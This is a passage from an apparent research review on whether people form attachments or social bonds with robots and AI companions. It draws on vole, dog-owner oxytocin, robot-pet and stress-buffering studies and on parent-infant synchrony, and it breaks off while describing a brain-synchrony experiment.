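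He might also insist on the original even though the copy has the same history. Khan and Blagrove treat this as the result that selectivity predicts, but that standard is probably too strict for software. If the copy is perfect and nobody tells him which is which, he has no basis for a preference, and a consistent one would suggest that the transfer had lost something. If he does know which is which, his choice shows that he cares about having the original, much as someone might refuse an exact replica of a wedding ring. Biologists have never required this of voles, because nobody can offer a vole a perfect duplicate of its mate. A steady preference for Iris with their history, over both the erased Iris and another character with the same history, would be closer to what the vole test measures.

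Such an experiment is impossible with animals because no two voles are identical and nobody can transfer one vole's memories of a partner to another. Khan and Blagrove point out that biologists have had to approach this comparison indirectly for fifty years, whereas an artificial partner can be duplicated exactly and its history moved, withheld or restored. The same user can also face every option many times, which is necessary because a chatbot's replies vary by chance. The main practical obstacle is that usually only the company holds the saved conversations. The main ethical obstacle is that a user who believed his companion's memory was gone for good could be badly upset, so the researchers should erase a copy and tell him that the original is safe.

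Researchers could use the same three versions to test bodily regulation, which Khan and Blagrove consider harder to fake, by measuring the man's stress response with each. But if he cannot tell the loaded copy from the original, there is no obvious reason his cortisol should differ between them.

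## Dogs and robot pets: bonds with partners that are not human

In vole experiments, both partners belong to the same species, whereas an AI companion and its user have almost nothing in common biologically. Dogs are the best-studied case in between. They form ties with particular people, which researchers have examined using tests first designed for human infants. Some robot makers have copied the traits that make pets appealing, so studies of robot pets can show which parts of these ties a machine can also produce.

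The evidence is strongest on the dog's side. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) reviews several experiments in which dogs explored and played more when their owner was present, and did better at a problem-solving task with their owner in the room than with a stranger. For these dogs, the owner is a secure base. In another experiment, when a stranger approached in a threatening way, dogs whose owner was there reacted more confidently and showed fewer signs of stress, which suggests that the owner is also a safe haven.

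It is less clear that people are attached to their dogs in the same sense. Khan and Blagrove cite findings that people often want to be near their pets as much as near their fathers or siblings, and tests in which pets gave people a secure base and a safe haven. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, cite brain scans of mothers in which pictures of their child and of their dog activated a common network of areas related to emotion and reward. But if people respond to dogs as they do to children, many owners may have a caregiving bond with their dog, like a mother's with her baby, rather than an attachment to it.

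### A loop of gaze and oxytocin

In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*, Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues (2015) proposed a mechanism for the bond between dogs and their owners. They measured oxytocin in the urine of 30 owners and their dogs before and after each pair spent half an hour together. It rose in the dogs that gazed longest at their owners, and in those dogs' owners. Owners with larger increases tended to have dogs with larger increases. The researchers found no such pattern in 11 wolves, even when the wolves were with the people who had raised them.

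Researchers then gave oxytocin to a new group of dogs. The female dogs gazed at their owners for longer, and their owners' oxytocin rose even though the owners had received none. The male dogs showed no such effect.

In the proposed loop, a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin. The owner then strokes and talks to the dog more, which raises the dog's oxytocin and leads it to gaze more. According to MacLean and Hare, the same kind of loop helps mothers bond with their infants, and dogs came to benefit from it during domestication by giving the same cues as babies. They thought the implications would be far-reaching if the findings "stand the test of time".

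The findings on gaze and oxytocin between dogs and their owners have held up rather badly so far. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and found that 82% of the dog owners were women, compared with 55% of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women with either animal and stayed flat or fell slightly in men. The owner's sex had a larger effect than the animal's species, although the effect of sex narrowly missed statistical significance. Dogs and wolves also did not differ significantly in how well gaze predicted oxytocin. With only 11 wolves, the study had a 71% chance of missing a correlation as strong as the one found with dogs. These criticisms mainly affect the claim that the loop is special to dogs, and Kekecs and colleagues still thought the experiment informative about whether a loop exists.

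The wolves had also lived in enclosures, while the dogs were pets. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) removed that difference by testing 10 wolves and 11 dogs, all hand-raised in the same way and living in packs. Each animal could come to a fence for petting. The wolves spent 73% of the session in contact with the person who had raised them, but 32% with a person who was only familiar. The pack dogs spent 88% and 69%, respectively. Petting did not raise oxytocin in either species, and oxytocin was highest after food.

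In a study of ten pet dogs, by contrast, dogs that spent more time in contact with their owners had higher oxytocin, but contact with a familiar person showed no such link. Yet the dogs did not spend significantly longer with their owners than with the familiar person. A preference for a partner and a link between contact and oxytocin can therefore each occur without the other, much as some voles bonded without an oxytocin receptor.

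Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested whether the oxytocin response depends on the relationship. On different days, each of 20 women spent 15 minutes cuddling her own dog, a dog she knew slightly or a furry toy dog, or stroking her own dog with an artificial hand while looking away. On average, oxytocin did not change in the women or the dogs in any condition. It rose by more than a tenth in eight dogs after their owner cuddled them, and in eight dogs after their owner ignored them and cuddled the toy. Among the women, it rose in 13 of 20 after they cuddled their own dog and in 12 of 19 after they cuddled the toy.

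Measurement problems may partly explain the result. Dogs rarely empty their bladders completely, so urine from before the session dilutes the sample, and the team got inconsistent results when it reanalysed stored samples in earlier work. But other studies have also had mixed results. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues count four that measured oxytocin in dogs' urine before and after friendly contact with a person, and only one found a consistent rise. In the 2015 study, oxytocin rose only in the eight of the 30 dogs that gazed longest. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues also warn that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

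Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) found part of the effect again in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*. Oxytocin also made dogs of ancient Japanese breeds gaze more at their owners. Two strangers sat in the room to make the situation more stressful, and in a commentary on the study, Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) ask whether the hormone reflects the rewards of the relationship or a way of coping with stress. The 2026 review *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* still presents the loop as the field's "signature finding". The loop is a plausible mechanism, but dogs' behavior is much stronger evidence that they bond with people.

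### Robots that ask for a hug

In *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, Imamura, Gozu and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar response to a robot. They used the LOVOT, a warm robot 43 centimetres tall that follows people with a camera, makes seal-like sounds and moves its arms as if asking for a hug. They chose it partly because it can meet a person's gaze, which had seemed to matter in the dog study. Twenty-four women who had lived with a LOVOT for more than two months brought their own to a room furnished like a home. Another 23 women, who had never had one, met a robot the researchers provided. Each woman spent 15 minutes with the robot, because people in a pilot study got bored by 20 minutes.

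Owners hugged the robots for 40 seconds on average, and non-owners for five. Oxytocin levels in morning urine were about 2.2 times as high in owners as in non-owners, but the 15-minute session did not raise oxytocin in either group. Cortisol, the stress hormone, fell by an average of 37.5% in owners and 17% in non-owners. It did not fall when non-owners spent the same amount of time without a robot.

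The cortisol result is reasonable evidence that the robot calms people, but it calmed both its owners and women who had just met it. The larger fall in owners might reflect a tie to their own robot. It might also reflect their slightly higher starting level, since the two groups ended up at similar levels. The study did not include the most useful comparison, which would have been owners holding somebody else's LOVOT.

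The oxytocin result is harder to interpret. Nobody measured the owners' oxytocin before they bought their robots, so women with high oxytocin may be more likely to buy one. The owners also arrived more anxious and in a worse mood than the non-owners, and stress can raise oxytocin. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the LOVOT.

Studies of other robots have found different oxytocin responses. Imamura and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of contact with a robotic seal lowered oxytocin, while pain and stress also fell. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions face to face with a humanoid robot that sometimes made mistakes. The strongest link was between high oxytocin and reduced trust when a robot with animated gestures made a mistake. Topoglu and colleagues think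 the hormone may have made people more alert to the robot's mistakes rather than fonder of it. As with voles, researchers cannot identify a bond from oxytocin levels alone.

### Paro switched off, and AIBO repaired

Paro is a robotic seal, 55 centimetres long, that moves its head, eyes and flippers and responds to touch and voices. *Social robotics to support older people with dementia*, a 2023 trial plan, describes it as designed to calm patients in hospitals and nursing homes. Staff can turn off its robotic features, so researchers can compare a responsive seal with an equally soft one that doesn't move or respond.

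A trial by Moyle and colleagues compared a working Paro, a robot seal, with an inert version and with usual care among care-home residents who had dementia. According to the review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, the sessions lasted 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. The analysis of daytime movement covered 67 residents with a working Paro, 55 with the inert version and 53 with usual care. Step counts by day and by night fell further in the Paro group. The drop in steps does not show that residents were fond of the seal or had bonded with it, though less pacing may well be welcome in people with dementia.

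Khan and Blagrove compare this trial with an earlier study in which a care home's residents shared two Paros. Within a month, the residents socialised more and the levels of stress hormones in their urine had improved. That study had no control group, so any interesting new visitor might have had the same effect. Moyle's trial had the right control but didn't measure hormones. Residents shared robots in both studies, so neither could show whether anyone preferred one particular seal.

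An experiment by Geva and colleagues found that touching the robot Paro reduced pain and stress more when it was on than when it was off. This suggests that the robot's responses add to the benefit of touching something soft, whereas the small experiment with infant monkeys found no such benefit from responsive surrogates.

The best evidence of selectivity comes from AIBO, Sony's robot dog. After Sony withdrew support for it in 2014, some owners paid other firms to keep their own robots running rather than replace them with newer models. Khan and Blagrove regard this as an unplanned version of the substitution experiment they propose, in which a person chooses between their own machine and near-identical ones. The newer models were not a close match, though, so owners might just have preferred the old design.

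In interviews, some bomb-disposal operators described refusing a functionally identical replacement because they wanted their own robot repaired. Their accounts depend on memory, but they had little reason to treat the machines as companions. This selectivity isn't enough to establish a bond, though. Someone may pay a lot to repair a grandparent's watch when a new one would keep better time, but that doesn't mean the watch has bonded with them or calms them under stress.

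### Four questions for any human–robot pair

Khan and Blagrove have turned the criteria for attachments and bonds into a test that researchers can apply to a person and a machine. It asks four questions:

1. Is there a tie at all? It has to last, matter to the person, make them seek contact, and cause distress when something actually interrupts it.
2. Is the tie selective? The person has to prefer this machine to an equally capable alternative.
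3. What does the machine regulate? Its presence has to have a measurable effect on the person's bodily or emotional state, such as a smaller stress response.
4. Does it provide security? The person has to turn to it under threat, and explore more freely when it is available.

A relationship counts as an attachment if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are yes, and as a social bond if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are yes. Other combinations lead to lesser conclusions. Khan and Blagrove do not treat these as weaker degrees of a bond, because a person can prefer one robot without being calmed by it, or be calmed by any robot of that kind.

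| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A selective tie that provides security | None found |
| Affective social bond | A selective tie that regulates the person's state | None found |
| Affiliative preference | A selective tie, with regulation untested | AIBO owners who paid for repairs |
| Affectional tie | A tie, with selectivity and regulation untested | Families who kept a robot for four years after a trial |
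| Non-specific regulation | An effect on the person that may not depend on this particular machine | Women who spent 15 minutes with a LOVOT |
| No relationship to classify | Too little to establish any tie | People who heard two short speeches from a robot |

For the fourth question, they suggest reversing an experiment on dogs. In the original, dogs worked on a puzzle with their owner absent, silent or encouraging. In the new version, a person would work on a very hard or insoluble problem under the same three conditions, first with their own robot and then with an unfamiliar one of the same kind. If the person persisted longer when their own robot was present, even if it was silent, but not when the unfamiliar one was, their robot would be acting as a secure base. The experiment needs little more than a camera and several sessions, so a chatbot version should be feasible too.

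Khan and Blagrove applied the test to published studies and found "no relationship to classify" in seven of them, although the researchers in all seven had written about "bonds" or "bonding". That verdict seems reasonable for one study in which 16 people rated the statement "I felt a bond with the Robot while it was speaking" after two speeches of under three minutes each.

Another of the seven is more debatable. Toddlers who spent five months with a robot in their classroom came to treat it as a peer, but the researchers did not record whether the children were upset without it. Khan and Blagrove rightly insist that "not tested" differs from "not met", but the label "no relationship to classify" does not make that distinction. They were more lenient with the families in the table. Of 19 families, 18 still had the same robot four years later, and Khan and Blagrove counted this as an affectional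 tie, although nobody had observed a separation there either.

Khan and Blagrove's main finding is that no human–robot pair in the literature has been shown to meet both criteria for a social bond, selectivity and regulation. None of the studies with the best bodily measurements are among those with the best evidence of a lasting relationship. Khan and Blagrove examined a representative sample of the literature rather than searching it systematically, so they may have missed an exception.

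One study came close to showing that children use a robot as a safe haven. Researchers placed robots in homes for a week and then briefly separated children from a parent. The children touched the robot more during the separation, as one would expect if they were turning to it for comfort. But the comparison group had no robot, and the researchers did not offer a second robot, so any soft, moving object might have had the same effect.

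Most evidence about dog owners would struggle to meet this standard. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared people's oxytocin response to their own dog with their response to another familiar dog, and they found no difference when they made the comparison. Khan and Blagrove cite research in which dogs reduced children's stress responses, but the comparison was between a dog, a friendly adult and a toy dog, not between the child's own dog and another dog. The lack of any proven bond with a robot therefore reflects the experiments researchers have run as much as it reflects robots themselves.

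### The open half of the loop

In a pair of bonded animals, each partner's behaviour affects the other's body, and these effects strengthen their bond. A robot can give the cues that affect a person, but it has no hormones or bodily needs for the person to regulate. Khan and Blagrove describe this feedback loop as open on the machine's side, and say it is still unknown whether a bond or an attachment requires a closed loop.

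When Nagasawa's team gave oxytocin to female dogs, the owners could respond only to the dogs' behavior, such as longer gazing, because they had no access to the dogs' hormones. So a machine that behaved the same way could in principle trigger the same response in a person, whatever was happening inside it. The LOVOT study came close to testing this, and 15 minutes with a robot that could meet their gaze did not raise the women's oxytocin. But 15 minutes with a real dog often fails to raise it too, so the result does not show that the robot's lack of hormones was the reason.

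A feedback loop might also matter over months rather than minutes. A dog that becomes attached to its owner follows her, protests when she leaves and greets her when she returns, which gives her new reasons to care for it. Engineers could program a robot to do the same. Khan and Blagrove mention work on a robot whose simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine change how it treats a user according to their shared history. Such a robot would respond differently to different people, but having a number labelled "oxytocin" does not by itself mean the robot would lose anything if the relationship ended.

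Research on pets is the main precedent, besides research on belief in God, for applying these criteria beyond human partners. It suggests that an attachment figure need not be human or able to talk. But dogs have needs and attachments of their own, so this research doesn't settle whether a machine can be an attachment figure.

Khan and Blagrove do not think a bond requires a physical robot. A body determines which kinds of regulation are possible, since a chatbot cannot warm or stroke anyone. They predict that a chatbot, an animated character and a robot that nobody can touch will all regulate people through the same channels. They expect a robot offering responsive touch to differ only in the effects that depend on contact. They also think sharing a room with a robot may strengthen effects that need no touch, such as relief from stress, so a chatbot might provide the same kinds of comfort,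 but less.

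## Stress relief from a held hand, a voice and a text message

An AI companion on a phone can send text and often speak, but it cannot hold anyone's hand. Psychologists have measured how touch, speech and text from a loved one affect a person under stress, which gives some idea of how much the lack of touch matters. A few researchers have taken similar measurements from people talking to AI, or to what they believed was AI.

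### Why company is calming

Stress raises heart rate and blood pressure within seconds. Cortisol rises more slowly because the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, first has to start a chain of hormones that leads to the release of cortisol into the blood. Stress buffering can make either response smaller or help the body recover sooner once the threat has passed. Experiments on buffering measure different parts of this process, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

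One explanation for buffering is social baseline theory, which the psychologists James Coan and Lane Beckes developed. It holds that the human brain treats having trusted people nearby as normal and adjusts its effort accordingly. *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context* explains that, on this view, a person sitting alone in a laboratory is below their baseline rather than in a neutral condition, and their brain has to work harder to make up for the missing company.

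*The economy of social resources and its influence on spatial perceptions* uses ostriches to illustrate how being in a group saves effort. Ostriches have to look for food and watch for predators at the same time. An ostrich in a group has to compete for food, but it spends so much less time watching for predators that it still benefits overall. *Loneliness, Social Integration and Consumption of Sugar-Containing Beverages* calls this risk distribution and distinguishes it from load sharing, in which people save effort by trusting and depending on someone close to them.

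The theory is hard to separate from the simpler idea that company adds comfort, since both predict that people will be calmer with a partner than alone. Their predictions about brain activity differ more. If a partner helped people control their fear, the brain areas that regulate emotion might be more active when the partner is present. The theory instead predicts less activity in those areas, because a partner makes a threat seem less in need of watching.

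### Holding hands under threat of a shock

The best-known test, *Lending a Hand* (Coan, Schaefer and Davidson, 2006), scanned the brains of 16 very happily married women who had electrodes on one ankle. A red X on the screen meant a one-in-five chance of an electric shock within seconds, and a blue O meant no shock. Each woman went through the procedure three times, once holding her husband's hand, once holding the hand of a male experimenter she could not see and had not met, and once holding nobody's hand.

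Holding either hand reduced the women's response to the red X in several brain areas involved in bodily arousal and preparing to move. Holding the husband's hand also reduced activity in areas involved in regulating emotion, as social baseline theory predicts. The women found the experience less unpleasant with him than with the stranger or alone. Even among these happy couples, the higher a woman rated her marriage, the less her hypothalamus tended to respond while she held her husband's hand. There was no such pattern with the stranger, but correlations from 16 people are very uncertain.

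*Relationship status and perceived support in the social regulation of neural responses* (Coan, Beckes and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 110 men and women in their twenties. Each brought an opposite-sex spouse, cohabiting partner, dating partner or friend. The main result held up. In two of the areas that had responded less in 2006, activity under threat was about half as high when participants held that person's hand as when they held no hand.

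The stranger's hand, however, did not help this time, and people felt worse holding it than they did alone. Other experiments have found that a stranger's hand helps a little. In one of them, reported in *Soothing the emotional brain*, people looked at upsetting pictures related to their own lives. Coan and colleagues conclude that strangers calm some people some of the time.

Whether the hand belonged to a spouse or a friend also made no detectable difference. The experiment had fewer than 30 pairs of each kind, so it could easily have missed a difference. *Social domain based modulation of neural responses to threat* did find differences when 42 women faced the threat of shock with either a romantic partner or a friend present. Still, the 2017 result suggests that people do not need a romantic relationship to get this kind of relief, which is relevant to the many users who treat an AI as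 a friend.

People who generally felt well supported by family and friends were calmed more by their partner's hand and, if anything, slightly less by the stranger's. The state of the relationship also seems to matter. Johnson, Burgess Moser and colleagues (2013), in *Soothing the Threatened Brain*, used the same procedure before and after couples therapy and found that the partner's hand became more calming. Touch alone cannot explain the relief, because it was the same partner's hand both times.

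Most studies of chatbots have no equivalent of the stranger's hand, which would be an unfamiliar companion that writes equally kind replies.

### A mother's voice and a mother's messages

Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues (2011), in *Instant messages vs. speech*, took away touch, and then the voice as well. They recruited 68 girls aged between seven and a half and twelve, and gave them a standard stress test for children. Each girl had to speak and do arithmetic for about 15 minutes in front of adults who had trained themselves to keep a blank expression. The researchers then assigned the girls at random to four groups of 17:

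- Girls in the first group spent 15 minutes with their mothers, who could talk to them and hug them.
- The second group talked to their mothers on the phone.
- The third exchanged instant messages with their mothers, who were at another computer in the laboratory.
- The fourth rested alone.

The researchers had told the mothers to be as supportive as possible. Afterwards all the girls watched a neutral film for an hour, and the researchers measured cortisol in their saliva and oxytocin in their urine.

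Half an hour after the stress test, cortisol had fallen below its starting level in the girls who had seen or phoned their mothers. In the girls who had messaged their mothers, it was as far above the starting level as in the girls who had been alone. Oxytocin was highest after a meeting or a phone call, with no significant difference between the two, and messaging produced no more of it than sitting alone. Seltzer and colleagues concluded that the sound of a familiar voice, rather than the words, probably comforted the girls.

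That fits an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which a mother's speech worked about as well as her touch. The result for text is less certain. The published statistics imply that the analysis covered only 54 girls for cortisol and 55 for oxytocin, or about 14 per group. Oxytocin in urine is also a poor guide to what happens in the brain, as the studies of dogs and their owners showed.

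Seltzer and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The girls typed much faster than their mothers, so a girl who wanted comfort may have spent much of the time waiting for it, which could itself be stressful. The mothers' messages were also very similar. Most were questions about how the test had gone, loving words, or remarks about unrelated matters such as dinner. The mothers also knew that the researchers might be reading. And in 2011, girls of this age may have been used to messaging their friends but not their mothers.

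Text messages worked better in an experiment with adults. Hooker, Campos and Pressman (2018), in *It just takes a text*, found that messages from a partner can reduce a woman's cardiovascular response to stress. According to Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, 75 women waited to do mental arithmetic and speak in public, and some received texts from their romantic partner in another room. Comforting texts made the women feel supported, but the texts that lowered their bodily stress weren't openly supportive. Perhaps an encouraging message also reminds the reader that she has something to worry about.

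Differences between the two experiments may explain their different results. Hooker's texts arrived before the stressful task and Seltzer's after it. Hooker's team measured the heart and blood pressure, while Seltzer's measured hormones. A grown woman is also probably more comfortable texting her partner than a nine-year-old is messaging her mother. Text from a loved one can evidently calm the body in some circumstances, but only Seltzer's experiment compared text with speech, and speech was clearly more effective. It is reasonable to expect that text calms the body less than a voice does, even when a loved one writes it, though one small study of girls is weak evidence for a general rule.

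A chatbot would be a good way to test the slow-typing explanation, because it replies within seconds, at length, and to what the user has just written. If its text also failed to lower cortisol, slow replies could not be the reason.

### Heart rate and cortisol during conversations with AI

Chatbots appear to reduce self-reported stress. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled six studies of adolescents and young adults and found a moderate benefit, about four tenths of a standard deviation, over various comparison conditions. Far fewer studies have taken bodily measurements, and so far these do not show that talking to an AI buffers stress.

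In the most recent study, *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults discussed something stressful with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. Half of them wore a ring that recorded their sleep, heart rate and activity, and their chatbot could use these data. Most of the data were daily summaries, so they reveal little about how anyone's body responded during a chat, and there are no ring data from the other half for comparison. The ring group reported a 14.2% fall in stress, against 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

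*Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 297 people to talk with a person, talk with a chatbot, or be in a control condition. It measured heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which usually falls when the body is under strain. It fell in both kinds of conversation. Talking to a person reduced loneliness and increased feelings of connection more than talking to a chatbot did.

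Proctor and colleagues interpret the fall in heart-rate variability as "social activation energy", a short-term strain on the body that leads to connection. If so, the chatbot users underwent a similar strain but gained less from it. However, the fall could also come from the mental effort of conversation, or from speaking, which changes breathing and therefore heart-rate variability. The experiment did not set out to comfort people who were frightened or upset, so it doesn't show that chatbots are bad for people under stress. It does count against the assumption that a friendly chat relaxes the body simply because it is pleasant.

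*Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 163 healthy volunteers played patients receiving deliberately upsetting news. They were told first that they might have Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, and then that a genetic test had confirmed it. The volunteers knew the test was not real. Each heard the news from a human doctor in person, a human doctor by video, an "AI physician" that sent text, or an "AI physician" that appeared as a talking figure on the screen. In fact, one of the researchers controlled both AI physicians, mostly by choosing from prepared lines.

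People rated their stress at about 52 on average with the supposed AI and 64 with the human doctors, although Mayer and colleagues had expected the AI to be more stressful. Cortisol fell over the session in every group, and about 50% faster in the two AI groups combined. When the two were analyzed separately, the text group did not differ reliably from the in-person doctor group, and the evidence that the talking-figure group differed was borderline.

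This result doesn't show that AI comforts people better than doctors do, because the doctor in this experiment delivered the bad news rather than arriving afterwards to help. A human doctor may have been more stressful to face, since people worry about how they come across to others. The AI consultations may also have affected people less. Those who found the situation more believable generally reported more stress, and the talking figure was the least believable of the four. People who got the news by text remembered less of it than those who got it by video. The team also collected its data in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the volunteers had probably never had a fluent conversation with a machine.

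An older, smaller experiment comes closer to a true test of buffering. According to *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions*, Kothgassner and colleagues had 56 students wait five minutes before a stress test. Some got support from a real person in the waiting room. Others waited in virtual reality with an avatar that represented a person, with a computer-controlled figure, or alone. Both virtual figures gave pre-programmed answers.

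After the stress test, students who had waited with the computer-controlled figure or alone had higher heart rates than those who had waited with a real person. MedUni Vienna presented the study as evidence that support through a human-controlled avatar works as well as support face to face. The result was less encouraging for software with no person behind it, but the computer-controlled figure did not differ significantly from the avatar, and each group had only about 14 students. A modern chatbot would also give far better answers than the scripted figure did.

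### Which parts of the comfort an AI can supply

An AI can write a supportive reply. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies in which AI-written messages of support matched human ones and sometimes outdid them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) suggest that AI support is more effective after minor upsets, such as a rude remark, because people don't think an AI can feel much. But feeling supported is different from being physically calmer. In Hooker's experiment, the comforting texts made the women feel supported, but the other texts calmed them. A well-written message also doesn't always make up for the lack of a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) found that even someone the user had never met helped more than a chatbot did.

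AI systems can now easily be given a voice as well, and if Seltzer and colleagues are right about text, that is the most promising addition. But the girls in their experiment who heard a voice had known it all their lives. None heard a kind stranger on the phone, so the experiment cannot show whether a warm tone is enough or whether the listener has to love the speaker. An AI voice might become familiar after months of daily use, but it would still lack a lifelong history with the listener.

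Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with long-time users of a voice companion. After the stress test, some would talk to their own companion, some would type to it, some would talk to an unfamiliar one with an equally pleasant voice, and some would sit alone. No one appears to have done this. Trials of voice chatbots have mostly measured feelings, as in the four-week trial of loneliness and dependence that George Mason University (2025) summarises.

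A phone cannot provide touch, which has measurable benefits under stress. In *Warm partner contact is related to lower cardiovascular reactivity*, people who had ten minutes of warm contact with their partner and then a 20-second hug showed smaller rises in blood pressure and heart rate during a speech than people who had rested quietly. Huggable robots may partly substitute for human touch, since cortisol fell among women who held a LOVOT. But Seltzer's phone calls worked about as well as meetings that included touch, so a lack of touch does not rule out a calming effect on the body.

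Presence is harder to judge because it may not require anyone to be in the room. University of Arizona's *Having a Partner Present* reports that thinking about a romantic partner limited the rise in blood pressure under stress as effectively as having the partner there. A mental image cannot reply, speak or touch, so it presumably works by reminding people that they have someone. Users of AI companions could have such an image too. Researchers could easily test whether it has the same effect by giving users a stressful task on two days, asking them to think beforehand of their companion on one day and of a chatbot they use only for work on the other.

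Social baseline theory gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot would relieve stress as well as a partner does. According to the theory, a partner's presence saves effort because people expect the partner to notice danger and help deal with it. A chatbot can take over some mental work, such as planning a difficult conversation, but it cannot smell smoke or drive anyone to hospital. Sharing mental work also does not necessarily calm the body. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found no change in heart rate, heart-rate variability or sweating when people did tasks with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. However, those people were working rather than frightened, and the brain may respond to the expectation of help regardless of what kind of help is available.

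## Synchrony between two bodies, and what a machine can match

When two people talk or play, they continually adjust to each other, and their movements, voices and heart rhythms can begin to change together. Psychologists call this synchrony. Some think it helps create bonds, which would make it harder for people to bond with an AI companion that has no body.

### Feldman's account of parents and infants

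The best-known theory comes from Ruth Feldman, who studies how social relationships develop at Reichman University in Israel. *Parent–Infant Synchrony* defines synchrony as "the temporal coordination of micro-level social behavior". For example, a baby looks at its mother, she smiles and says something, the baby coos, and she answers. When the baby looks away, she waits. A mother can also answer a kick with a sound, so synchrony isn't the same as copying. According to *Why Synchrony Matters during Mother-Child Interactions*, it also builds on familiarity with the other person's habits and rhythms.

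The coordination happens at several speeds. Feldman scores behaviour such as gaze and facial expression second by second. *Mother and infant coordinate heart rhythms through episodes of interaction synchrony* reports that mothers and their three-month-olds coordinated their heart rhythms with a lag of less than a second. This coordination was closer while their expressions or voices were in synchrony. Feldman's account also includes a coordinated release of oxytocin, which takes minutes.

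A young infant can do little to calm itself. In this theory, the parent helps to calm it, and the child gradually learns to do this alone. The experience also teaches the child what to expect of other people, which prepares it for later friendships and romances. *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* describes how Feldman followed children for 13 years and found that synchrony in the first year predicted their IQ, behaviour and empathy. This fits the theory, but an easy-going baby is probably easier to synchronise with and might have done well anyway.

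### When one side stops responding

The still-face experiment shows what happens when a parent suddenly stops taking part. Woelflein, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Biobehavioral synchrony between three to four months old infants*, ran it with 94 mothers and their babies. Each mother played normally for two minutes, looked away for ten seconds, then turned back and kept a neutral face for two minutes without touching the baby. She then played normally for another two minutes.

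*Behavioral and facial thermal variations in 3-to 4-month-old infants* reports that infants usually smile less, look away and become upset when the mother's face goes still, and that they make fewer sounds. But *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* found that they vocalised for longer, apparently to restart the exchange.

The upset often carries over into the reunion. Woelflein's raters scored the pairs' behavioural synchrony at 3.71 out of 5 in the first play period, but only 3.43 in the last. Not every baby reacts. *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry* used a version adapted for smartphones and found that 68% of infants showed the expected drop in positive emotion and only 53% showed the expected rise in negative emotion.

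This isn't necessarily a sign of attachment, because the partner doesn't have to be the mother. In *Universality without uniformity*, three-month-olds in urban Germany and rural Ecuador looked at an experimenter much less once the experimenter's face went still. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2017), in *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, found distress in newborns no more than four days old, months before babies begin to protest at separation. The infants were probably reacting to the loss of contingent responses, whoever had been giving them. An adult who gets upset when a chatbot stops answering may be reacting to the same thing, so the upset alone would not show a bond.

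### Correlating two signals

To measure synchrony, researchers record each person's behaviour or bodily state as a series of numbers and calculate how closely the two series move together. Suppose Anna and Ben talk for a minute while sensors record their heart rates. The table shows, with invented numbers, how far each person's heart rate is above or below their own average in each ten-second period.

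| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A correlation runs from −1, when one signal always rises as the other falls, to 1, when they move together perfectly. Here it is 0.5. But from the second stretch on, each of Ben's numbers equals Anna's from ten seconds earlier, so comparing each of his numbers with her previous one gives a correlation of 1. This suggests that Anna leads and Ben follows.

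Real correlations are much smaller. *Infant-adult synchrony in spontaneous and nonspontaneous interactions* gives a range of 0.16 to 0.20 for the behaviour of infants and parents. Slow rhythms also often line up by chance, and everyone's heart may beat faster at the start of a session. Researchers therefore pair Anna's recording with those of people from other conversations and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best lag. If her correlation with fifty people she never met averages 0.45, her 0.5 with Ben means very little, but if it averages 0.05, something about Anna and Ben's conversation probably linked them.

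Woelflein and colleagues used this method on heart-rate variability data from 57 mother-infant pairs. They found no correlation between a mother's variability and her infant's at the same moment. But about ten seconds after an infant's variability fell, its mother's tended to rise, and after the infant's rose, the mother's tended to fall. The researchers think the mothers may have been steadying their babies rather than mirroring them.

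The correlation was only about −0.11, and it differed reliably from zero only during the first play period. It disappeared in the false pairs, but the researchers shuffled the pairs only once. Ten-second stretches are also too long to detect coordination that happens within a second. Mothers who reported fewer bonding difficulties had slightly better behavioural synchrony with their babies, but no more synchrony in their heart rhythms.

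### Brain rhythms of couples and strangers

In *Brain-to-Brain Synchrony during Naturalistic Social Interactions*, Kinreich, Djalovski and colleagues (2017) looked for synchrony between the brains of adults during an ordinary conversation. They recorded the brain's electrical rhythms through the scalp, using caps of electrodes. The participants were 24 couples who lived together and 25 pairs of men and women who had never met. Each pair sat about a metre apart and spent five minutes planning a fun day together.

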